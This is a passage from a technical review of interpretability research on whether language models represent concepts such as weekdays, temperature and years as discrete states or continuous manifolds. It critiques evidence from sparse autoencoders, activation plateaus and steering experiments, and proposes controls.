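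The stripes are weak evidence of clusters, since an SAE with these settings would also divide a continuous space into regions. Miao and colleagues did not test the model's own vectors for gaps. They found that the average cosine between the latents of retrained SAEs fell from 0.42 to 0.21 as the dictionary grew from 256 to 1,024 latents, and suggested that SAEs can tile positions in many ways. We would expect this drop if positions formed a continuum, but surplus latents alone can also reduce agreement.

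Their other evidence comes from the model's output. In 848,000 trials, they gradually removed one latent's contribution and measured the squared error in the rebuilt shape. The error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Parts of the object faded out and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. A jump in the output would count against the continuity null, so this evidence deserves more weight than the stripes.

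But part of the S-shape could come from the measurement. If the output changed in proportion to how much of the latent's contribution was removed, the squared error would still start flat and reach half its final value only after 71% was removed. The curve could flatten at the end because the model predicts whether each point in space is inside the object, and such predictions saturate. Removing a latent may also produce vectors that correspond to no real position. A more informative test would be to move gradually from one point's vector to its neighbour's and see whether the shape moves smoothly.

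### A claim about binary neurons

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) argues more narrowly that the MLPs in GPT-2 small make binary decisions about how to process continuous signals. In the last layer, seven neurons are active on most tokens, and an eighth is active mainly when the others are not. Balogh counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds 0.1.

If neurons had separate "off" and "on" states, moving this threshold within the gap would hardly change how often they were on. It changes a great deal:

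| Threshold | Seven usual neurons on (average) | Eighth neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 7.9% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 6.2% |

More than half of the seven neurons' outputs lie between 0.01 and 1, so there is no wide gap in that range. The neurons also don't all switch on and off together, since between one and six of them are on for 72% of tokens. The effect of removing the MLP's output shrinks gradually as more of them turn on. Removal raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3% when none of the seven is on, 26.7% when three are, and 10.1% when all are.

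Other figures are less impressive when compared with their baselines. Balogh reports that the eighth neuron and one of the seven are 95.7% mutually exclusive, meaning that only one is on in 95.7% of the cases where at least one is. Neurons that were on just as often, but independently of each other, would score about 89%. The on/off values of eight neurons also predicted whether a token was in the quarter needing the most non-linear processing as accurately as the full values did (79.2% against 78.8%), but neither did much better than always answering "no", which would be right about 75% of the time.

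The pattern is learned. It was absent from an untrained GPT-2, and none of 1,000 random groups of neurons showed an equally strong relationship. It did not appear in two larger GPT-2 models, but Balogh's tables for those models use the same neuron index numbers, and neurons that share an index in different models have no reason to play the same role. The results fit graded neurons with opposing tendencies at least as well as binary switches. A direct test would examine the neurons' inputs before the activation function, because that function squeezes strongly negative values towards zero, much as ReLU does.

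### Simulating both answers

Since each of these statistics can fail, a researcher should also run it on artificial data with a known answer. The artificial data should have the same covariance as the real activations, so that differences in spread and correlation can't affect the result.

Start with activations for one token in many contexts, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance. The simplest continuous dataset is a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. For a discrete dataset, choose a direction $u$ of length 1 and place two equally common states at $+a\,u$ and $-a\,u$ around the mean. Then add normal noise with covariance

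$$\Sigma - a^2\, u u^{T}$$

with $a$ small enough to leave some noise in every direction. The states contribute $a^2 u u^{T}$, so the total covariance is again $\Sigma$. If the variance along $u$ is 1, then $a$ = 0.6 leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the states are 1.5 of those standard deviations apart. With $a$ = 0.83, they are about 3 apart.

The researcher runs the same test on many copies of each dataset. The share of continuous copies in which the test finds clusters is its false-alarm rate, and the share of discrete copies in which it finds them is its power at that separation. Suppose a dip test finds one peak in the real activations, and its power is 3% at a separation of 1.5 standard deviations and 95% at a separation of 3. The result is good evidence against two equally common states 3 standard deviations apart, but almost no evidence against states 1.5 apart.

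The continuous data should also include skewed and curved versions with covariance $\Sigma$, such as a noisy ring. Otherwise, a mixture model could fit better than the normal distribution merely because real activations are skewed or curved. Clusters in the real activations are evidence against the continuity null only if the test rarely finds clusters in any of these continuous datasets.

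## The circle of weekdays

In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Researchers agree on where the days lie but disagree about the arcs between them. If activations also fall on the arcs in ordinary use and have intermediate meanings there, such as "late on Monday" or "Monday or Tuesday", the weekdays form a continuous feature. Otherwise, they are seven separate states, and researchers have added the curve that joins them.

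### When is a circle one feature?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. Parts like these are simpler to describe as separate features. For example, latitude and longitude together fill a plane, but they are simpler to treat as two features if they vary independently.

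Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so they defined two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates $a$ and $b$ under any rotation:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if, for some rotation, knowing one coordinate tells us nothing about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow strip:

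$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $v$ sets the strip's direction and $c$ sets its position. The strip's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the typical distance of the points from its centre line. Engels and colleagues used $\epsilon$ = 0.1. If one strip holds most of the points, the feature is probably a mixture of simpler ones. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

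To find candidates, they grouped the latents of an SAE by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the result in planes formed by successive principal components. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, they found circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively when sorted by $S(1 - M)$. The researchers had already picked them out by eye, so the ranking is only a check on the scores. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

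### The mixture index does not test continuity

A continuous ring and seven separate points get similar scores. Take points spread evenly around a ring of radius 1. The best strip just touches the ring's outer edge. Its centre line is 0.887 from the middle of the ring, and its half-width is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{0.5 + 0.887^2} \approx 0.113$$

The strip therefore runs from 0.773 to 1 and contains an arc of about 79 degrees, or 0.22 of the ring.

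If all the points sit at the seven corners of a regular heptagon, a strip through any two corners holds 2/7 of them, or about 0.29. The strip can't hold three corners, because three neighbouring corners need a width of 0.38 and the strip is only about 0.22 wide there.

Filling in the arcs lowers the index only from 0.29 to 0.22. A little noise hides this difference, since turning each corner into a round cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis also lowers the index, to about 0.21. The separability index doesn't distinguish the two arrangements either, because in both, one coordinate narrows the other down to a few values. Engels and colleagues wrote that their definition doesn't require continuity, although continuity would lower the mixture index further.

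### Do models use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved only 8, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can represent the weekdays in a circle without being able to calculate with it.

They fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle that places day number $\alpha$ at the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$. They then moved a prompt's activation to another day's point and set everything outside this plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

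The plane they had found by grouping latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the balance between the old and new answers nearly as far as a plane fitted to the task, with average logit differences of −2.01 and −2.58 respectively. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. When they applied both planes at layer 6 without refitting, the fitted plane had no effect, but the plane found by grouping still worked, with an average difference of −2.32. This is good evidence that the models compute with this plane.

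These interventions reveal little about the arcs between days, because they move activations from one day to another. Engels and colleagues also swept Mistral's activation over 100 angles and many radii, recording the answer with the highest logit at each point. The answer depended mainly on the angle. But it was always one of seven days, so a map of these answers would have sectors with sharp borders whether the logits changed gradually or abruptly.

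The researchers' evidence for continuity came from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which they tried because ordinary prompts produced no activations between the weekdays on the circle. The "very early" activations moved towards the previous day and the "very late" ones towards the next, as expected if the circle represented time continuously through the week. The researchers did not compare these shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time.

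### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the arcs by intervention. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations of questions with the same answer to get seven centroids, then drew a smooth closed curve through them.

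They built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the difference between two outputs $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

This is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no answer in common.

The researchers then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went mostly to words that aren't days. The total distance between the model's outputs and the output curve was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one.

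They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. The resulting path bent much like the activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99.

These results show that a curved path is better than a straight one for steering between weekdays. They are weaker evidence that the model itself uses the arcs between the days. All the data lie at seven places, and a summary of the work, Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the activations as seven clusters. Interpolation fills in the rest of both curves, and the high correlation between the curves is calculated partly from these interpolated points.

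The outputs could also be smooth because layer 28 is close to the output, and the last few layers could turn almost any gradual change in the activation into a gradual change in probability. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two days, which indicates uncertainty about the day rather than a time between them. We would need to know whether the activation is also at this halfway point when the model is actually uncertain between the two days.

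One of Wurgaft and colleagues' own experiments suggests that it may not. They made the problems harder for Llama 3.1 70B by adding as many as 20 days. As the model became less certain, its activations formed separate circles, stacked in a curved cylinder. General uncertainty therefore seems to have its own dimension, though this experiment did not test uncertainty between two particular neighbouring days.

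### Activation plateaus

Another way to examine the arcs is to measure how much small changes at each point affect the model's output. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took early activations from real text and rotated them in random directions. GPT-2 small's output stayed nearly the same until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this region of little change an activation plateau. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau.

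In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output typically changed little at first, then abruptly, then little again. When the prompts were very similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. It also changed almost linearly in untrained models, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size.

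Plateaus build up over many layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus* that the jump in GPT-2 Large became sharper as they put more layers between the intervention and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

They measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the later activation changes with number $j$ of the earlier one. Its Frobenius norm combines all the entries:

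$$\lVert J \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

If the earlier activation has $d$ numbers, a small change of size $\delta$ in a random direction produces a typical change of $\delta \lVert J \rVert_F / \sqrt{d}$. The norm $\lVert J \rVert_F$ was low on plateaus and high at the boundaries between them. A researcher can compute $\lVert Jt \rVert$ to measure sensitivity in a single direction $t$.

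If activations from real text lie on plateaus, low sensitivity in a region suggests that the model normally uses it. This evidence is limited, because nobody has fully explained why plateaus exist. One theory is that models in superposition have to suppress small errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found some support for it in six models. The models were more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two. The effect was small. With their typical exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger to leave the plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that there might be trivial explanations, for example that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it doesn't normally produce.

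### Seven minima

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim used plateaus to test the weekday circle. They ran sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." through Llama-3.1-8B and drew a closed curve $\sigma(u)$ through the seven centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. For a sentence about day $s$, with activation $a$ at the weekday token, they replaced $a$ with

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

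where $c_s$ is the centroid of day $s$. As $u$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation travels once around the circle.

When they did this at layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The activation at layer 28 also moved in steps. This matters because converting logits to probabilities can create steps on its own, and the layer-28 activation comes before that conversion. For example, if the log-odds of Tuesday over Monday rise steadily from −5 to 5 along the arc, Tuesday's probability goes from 10% to 90% within the middle 44% of the path.

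The Jacobian norm had seven minima, one at each weekday. They continued inside and outside the circle as seven spokes, which gave the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them:

| Model | Along the circle | Towards or away from its centre | Random direction outside it | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
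| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The minima in the norm are shallow. In Llama, the arcs are only 12% more sensitive than the days, and in GPT-2 XL there is almost no difference. If low sensitivity in all directions marks the regions that a model uses, this is modest evidence that the model doesn't use the arcs.

The first column is much more informative. A model that used the whole circle could suppress errors that push an activation off the circle, but it would have to preserve movement along it, because that movement would carry the meaning. Llama and Mistral suppress movement along the circle near each day, as we would expect if the days were separate states.

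### Why layer 28 gives a different answer

Steering at layer 28 produced a much smoother change, in agreement with Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the layer's closeness to the output. A change there affects the logits more directly than an early change, which passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it.

This fits what Shinkle and Heimersheim found about plateaus in general. But if every additional layer sharpens the steps, the smoothness at layer 28 is poor evidence for a continuum, and some of the sharpness at layer 2 comes from the measurement. A fair comparison would keep the number of intervening layers the same for weekdays and for a concept known to be continuous.

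The two experiments also steered different things. On the arithmetic questions, the weekday token holds the day in the question, while the last token comes to hold the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that steering the weekday token gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never from layer 22 onwards. Steering the last token never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The day in the question could therefore be discrete in early layers while the answer varies smoothly in late ones.

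### Times of day and uncertainty

Seven minima would not rule out a continuum if ordinary text still produced points on the arcs. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for something the arcs might represent, starting with times of day.

They used sentences such as "It was 9pm on Monday." and reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen, in which early times moved towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle represented time continuously through the week, times just before midnight would lie about halfway to the next day, a shift of roughly 26 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those observed for times of day.

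Llama represents the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. To see whether the model uses the part inside or outside this plane, the researchers took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the circle changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the "late minus early" direction outside the circle moved it 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the position between two days to determine the time. It may well represent time of day continuously, but along a separate axis.

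The arcs might instead represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly each one favoured one day over the other. They read the activation at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle towards the other day. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. For pairs of days two apart, the activations' average angle from the nearest spoke was about the same as before, roughly a fifth of the gap between neighbouring days.

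A simple average of the two days doesn't explain this pattern. On a regular heptagon, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 10% closer to the centre than the days themselves, compared with 38% for days two apart and 78% for days three apart. The average would also lie midway between the two spokes, but most of the activations were elsewhere.

However, the results are clearest for days two or three apart, where few people would expect uncertainty to follow the circle, because being unsure between Monday and Thursday would then look like being sure of Tuesday or Wednesday. A continuum is more plausible between neighbouring days. Across five alternative wordings, such as percentages and odds, neighbouring spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The experiment is therefore evidence against uncertainty following the circle in general, but it leaves some doubt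 about neighbouring days.

### Weekdays in natural text

Sentences written for an experiment might not capture whatever the arcs represent, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and examined the rest. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

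The researchers then replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The seven activations mostly moved together from one context to another, without rotating around the circle. After the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average from its seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven clusters appeared.

We can work out how much difference this subtraction makes. If the scatter is round and normally distributed, its standard deviation along one axis is the typical distance divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Before the subtraction, neighbouring days are

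$$\frac{0.90}{0.65/\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.96$$

standard deviations apart. That is just under the 2 needed for separate peaks, so a test on the raw activations would see no gap between neighbours. Afterwards they are about 5.5 apart, and the midpoint is only about 4% as dense as the clusters.

The gap therefore exists within each context but not across contexts. The subtraction is reasonable if later layers can also separate the day from the context, which the steps suggest but don't prove. A researcher could test this directly by taking two activations at the same place in the plane, one from a Monday shifted by its context and one from a Tuesday, and checking whether the model still treats them as different days.

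### Seven states or seven tokens?

The seven clusters could come from the words alone. English has seven names for the days, and each is a single token in these models. At layer 2, an activation still depends heavily on its own token, so the seven names should form seven clusters whatever the model does with the concept of a weekday.

The natural-text test has the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues read each activation at the weekday token itself, where the circle is clearest. An activation could therefore fall on the arcs only if the context shifted the representation of the day just named. The excerpts could not show where the model represents "midweek", "the weekend" or a date whose weekday the reader has to work out. Reading later tokens would help, but the circle shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size there. The uncertainty test avoids the problem by reading the activation at the final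 full stop, although its sentences still name the two days.

Weekday names in the output could also influence the result. Their logits change a lot as the activation moves around the circle, even in sentences where the model is very unlikely to produce one. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output and measured the change again. The effect became considerably smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared when they measured the change on random sets of other tokens. The weekday names therefore amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it.

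This control doesn't address the possibility that a model could react differently to "Monday" and "Tuesday" as words, and that this difference could spread to all its predictions. A better control would draw a closed curve through seven unrelated words, such as "table", "river" and "Paris", and measure the steps between them. If these steps were as sharp as those between weekdays, the weekday result would mainly show that words have plateaus. If the weekday steps were gentler, the model might treat neighbouring days as partly continuous.

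The arguments for a continuous ring fail despite this objection. Times of day and uncertainty were the two most natural candidates for what the arcs might represent, and neither behaved as it would on a continuum. The evidence is therefore against the continuity null for the weekday circle. It is much weaker evidence about features in general, because days of the week are discrete in the world and a model would be accurate to represent them as seven states.

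### Testing a concept that really is continuous

Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts, such as colour, to future work. Temperature would also be useful to study. Text about colour and temperature contains intermediate values, such as greenish blue or 15 degrees, so a researcher can check whether those values fall where a fitted curve predicts.

To test whether a model represents temperature as continuous, we can draw a curve through its average activations for 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, then check where its average activations for 5, 15 and 25 fall. If the representation is continuous, these should lie on the curve between their neighbours. Moving an activation from the 10-degree point to the 15-degree point should also make the model act as if it were 15 degrees, for example when it suggests what to wear. Because the numbers are also different tokens, we should read the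 activations at a later word that is the same in every sentence.

The experiment would also show whether the sensitivity test can detect a continuum. The weekday curve passes through exactly the seven points where real activations lie, so we can't tell whether the minima depend on the concept or on the choice of points. With temperature, we could draw one curve through 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees and another through 5, 15 and 25. If the minima on each curve fell at the values we had chosen for it, they would depend on the choice of points. If sensitivity were nearly constant along both curves, the seven weekday minima would be much more convincing evidence that weekdays are discrete.

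A small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained could serve as another check. It predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley, and the car's position is continuous. When they steered along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, but it blurred and then jumped when they steered along a straight line. Nobody has yet reported how the model's sensitivity varies along the fitted curve.

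Colour could help test separately whether activations are continuous and whether the model uses the values in between, two parts of the continuity null that weekdays don't separate. People divide a continuous range of shades into a few names, and a model might do the same at some layers only. Activations for descriptions of turquoise might fill the space between blue and green while the model's answer to "What colour is it?" still jumped from one name to the other. The activations would then be continuous but the behaviour discrete. To find out whether the model uses the values in between, a researcher would also need to ask for finer judgements, such as which of two shades is greener.

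## How autoencoders cut a continuous manifold into separate latents

Even if a model represents a concept such as temperature as a smooth curve, an SAE trained on the model's activations will produce separate latents, because its decoder can only add up vectors from a list. Some of these latents will look like discrete features, and some will even pass the usual matching tests.

### Eight latents on a circle

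Take activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE with $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions and one active latent at a time. If the activation is at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction, the best value for that latent is $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. Averaged over the circle, the unexplained share of the variance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

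This is about 18% for $n$ = 4, 5% for $n$ = 8 and 0.6% for $n$ = 24.

With eight latents, each covers a 45-degree arc. Its value is between 0.92 and 1 on that arc and 0 elsewhere, so it behaves almost like a switch. The texts that activate it all concern one part of the concept and are easy to describe. A researcher who examined only this latent would have no evidence that the circle is continuous.

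Turning all eight directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so two SAEs trained with different seeds can settle on different sets of directions. The error stays exactly the same only if the activations are evenly spread. If some values are much more common than others, some sets will give a lower error than others.

### A match that hides a shift

Now compare two such SAEs, with the second turned by half a step, or 22.5 degrees. Each latent has a cosine of 0.92 with its nearest neighbours in the other SAE, so a test with the usual threshold of 0.7 would match all eight. But each latent shares only half of its arc with either neighbour. Their co-activation is

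$$\rho = \frac{\sin(\pi/8) + (\pi/8)\cos(\pi/8)}{2\left(\pi/8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(\pi/4)\right)} \approx 0.50$$

A co-activation of 0.50 could also come from the splitting that Suvorikova and colleagues describe, in which one latent is divided equally among four. To tell the cases apart, a researcher should count partners in both directions:

| Relation between the SAEs | Partners of a latent in the first SAE | Partners of a latent in the second SAE |
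|---|---|---|
| Same discrete feature | One, at about 1 | One, at about 1 |
| One latent split into four | Four, at 0.50 | One, at 0.50 |
| Circle cut half a step apart | Two, at 0.50 | Two, at 0.50 |

On the circle, linking each latent to its partners joins all 16 into a closed ring, which discrete features would be unlikely to form by chance. The stable latents that Lim and colleagues matched across seeds don't show this pattern, because each had only one strong partner.

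Another statistic, which needs only one SAE, is the difference between the highest and second-highest latent values before the TopK rule sets the unselected latents to zero. On the circle, this difference ranges from 0 to 0.29, with all sizes about equally common, because many activations fall near a border between two arcs. If the activations sat in eight tight clusters at the latents' directions, the difference would nearly always be close to 0.29.

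### Larger dictionaries cut more finely

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective by itself makes a larger SAE split a latent into several narrower ones. Such splitting is therefore not reliable evidence of a continuum.

Suppose the decoder directions have length 1 and an L1 penalty applies to the latent values. If several latents combine to rebuild an activation of length $r$, their values must add up to at least $r$, because a straight line is the shortest path between two points. A latent pointing straight at the activation needs a value of exactly $r$. Using a narrower latent therefore never increases the penalty and usually reduces it. Dorrell finds that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, every direction that contains data gets its own latent. The proof concerns dictionaries much larger than any in use, with about 500,000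 latents for 1,000 activations.

The argument holds whether or not the data are continuous. It applies to a circle, to separate features such as "French" and "legal" that an SAE may merge into a compound, and to hierarchies. Dorrell points out that when a latent for base64 text splits into latents for letters and digits, the split is not evidence that the model lacks the broader concept.

### Can one manifold use up a dictionary?

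A latent used for a circle cannot represent anything else. In the example, going from $n$ to $n+1$ latents reduces the error by about $6.6/n^3$. Suppose the circle is present in 10% of activations and an equally strong discrete feature in one in a million. Until the circle has about 87 latents, giving it another reduces the total error more than adding a latent for the rare feature.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether this can get out of hand. They treated training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and costs $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

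$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

One latent is enough to capture a discrete feature, and a second doesn't reduce the loss further. If all features are discrete, the best SAE with $N$ latents assigns one to each of the $N$ most common features. But the reconstruction loss on a continuous manifold can keep falling as the SAE assigns more latents to it.

They assumed that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that each feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

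$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, the number of features an SAE finds grows as the number of latents to the power 0.7, so 100 times as many latents find 25 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as latents were added, and all the others were discrete. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, because almost all the other latents were used on the manifold.

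The circle is harmless by this standard because its error falls as $n^{-2}$. Shapes with more dimensions take many more latents to cover. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

The result changed when the activations also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, as they would if the concept could be present more or less strongly. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this geometry more realistic and call the result arguably their most important.

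A likely reason is that Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which use fixed thresholds. To cover only 1/24 of a circle of radius 1, a latent needs a threshold of about 0.99. An activation of length 0.9 can never reach that threshold, while one of length 2 reaches it from up to 60 degrees away. So the arc a latent covers can't stay narrow at every length. A TopK SAE instead compares latents with one another, and in the one-latent-at-a-time example, the angle alone determines which latent is active. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to TopK SAEs.

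### What real autoencoders showed

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of runaway tiling in Gemma Scope. The frequencies of its latents fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, between about −0.43 and −0.26. Their model then predicts no runaway tiling for any $\beta$. However, estimating $\alpha$ from latent frequencies treats each latent as one feature, which is wrong if the latents are tiling manifolds.

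The angles between latents are more direct evidence. On a circle with 26 latents, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.97. In some SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour that close. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents and found that each one's nearest neighbour was dead, meaning it did not activate on any of the more than 250 million tokens tested. In an SAE on the vision model Inception-v1, a considerable share of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

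The researchers left open whether real SAEs scale in the harmful way. Their evidence makes very fine tiling of curves unlikely in Gemma Scope, but it does not rule out coarse tiling. For example, if eight evenly spaced latents tile a circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, which would not stand out in a large dictionary.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

An autoencoder can also represent a circle without tiling it. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild every point exactly if two can be active at once. For example, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up". If only one can be active at a time, the same four latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained.

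Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, build their account on this difference. They model an activation as a sum of points, each on its own manifold, and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one of these manifolds:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group works for every point on it.
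- In shattering, the pure form of tiling, each latent covers its own stretch and few are active together.
- In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They tested this on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation combined four of them. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number active at once from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only as many latents as the space it spans has dimensions (two for a circle) and calculated how much of the manifold those latents could reconstruct.

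As the number of active latents increased, the SAEs went from shattering the manifolds to capturing them, and then to diluting them. The researchers report that capture peaked at about four active latents, but the latents formed the clearest groups at 8 to 16. The range of 8 to 16 makes more sense for exact reconstruction, because four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average. The test was also easier than one on a real model, because all 48 manifolds together need only about 126 of the 128 available dimensions, so there was little superposition.

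### Tuning curves in language models

Bhalla and colleagues then examined nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, including colour, age, temperature and years. The temperature prompts followed the form "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with 150 different values. The researchers read the activation at the last word, which was the same in every prompt, so the separate number tokens can't directly explain where each activation lies. The activations followed a smooth path. Steering the model from the average activation for one temperature range to the next gradually changed its next word from cold descriptions to hot ones. This is better evidence for a continuum than the weekdays provide, although the researchers did not test statistically for gaps.

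Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the same layer, and none captured the manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising as they added latents, and levelled off only when there were many more latents than the dimensions each manifold needed. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

They plotted each latent's activity against the value of the concept, a plot neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Many latents responded to a limited range of years, and their ranges overlapped. Others responded to years with the same last digit. Those are weaker evidence for tiling, because Llama's tokenizer splits "1987" into "198" and "7". The prompts ended with the year, so a latent for years ending in 7 may simply detect the current token.

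Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts on a curve, with SAE latents each covering part of it. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in other ordered quantities. They found comparable latents for bracket nesting depth in Gemma-2-2B. At one layer, 15 of the 20 latents that varied most with depth had a clear peak.

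In Bassi and Tomar's results, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was distinct. They describe bracket depth as a one-dimensional manifold, but a feature with two states, inside or outside brackets, would produce much the same averages.

The size of numbers, measured in powers of ten, gave a different result. Twelve of the top 20 latents had clear peaks, but their tuning curves were erratic and formed no orderly series. A linear probe could still partly predict the size from the activations, so an ordered quantity can be readable from the model without SAE latents covering it in order.

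### Putting the latents back together

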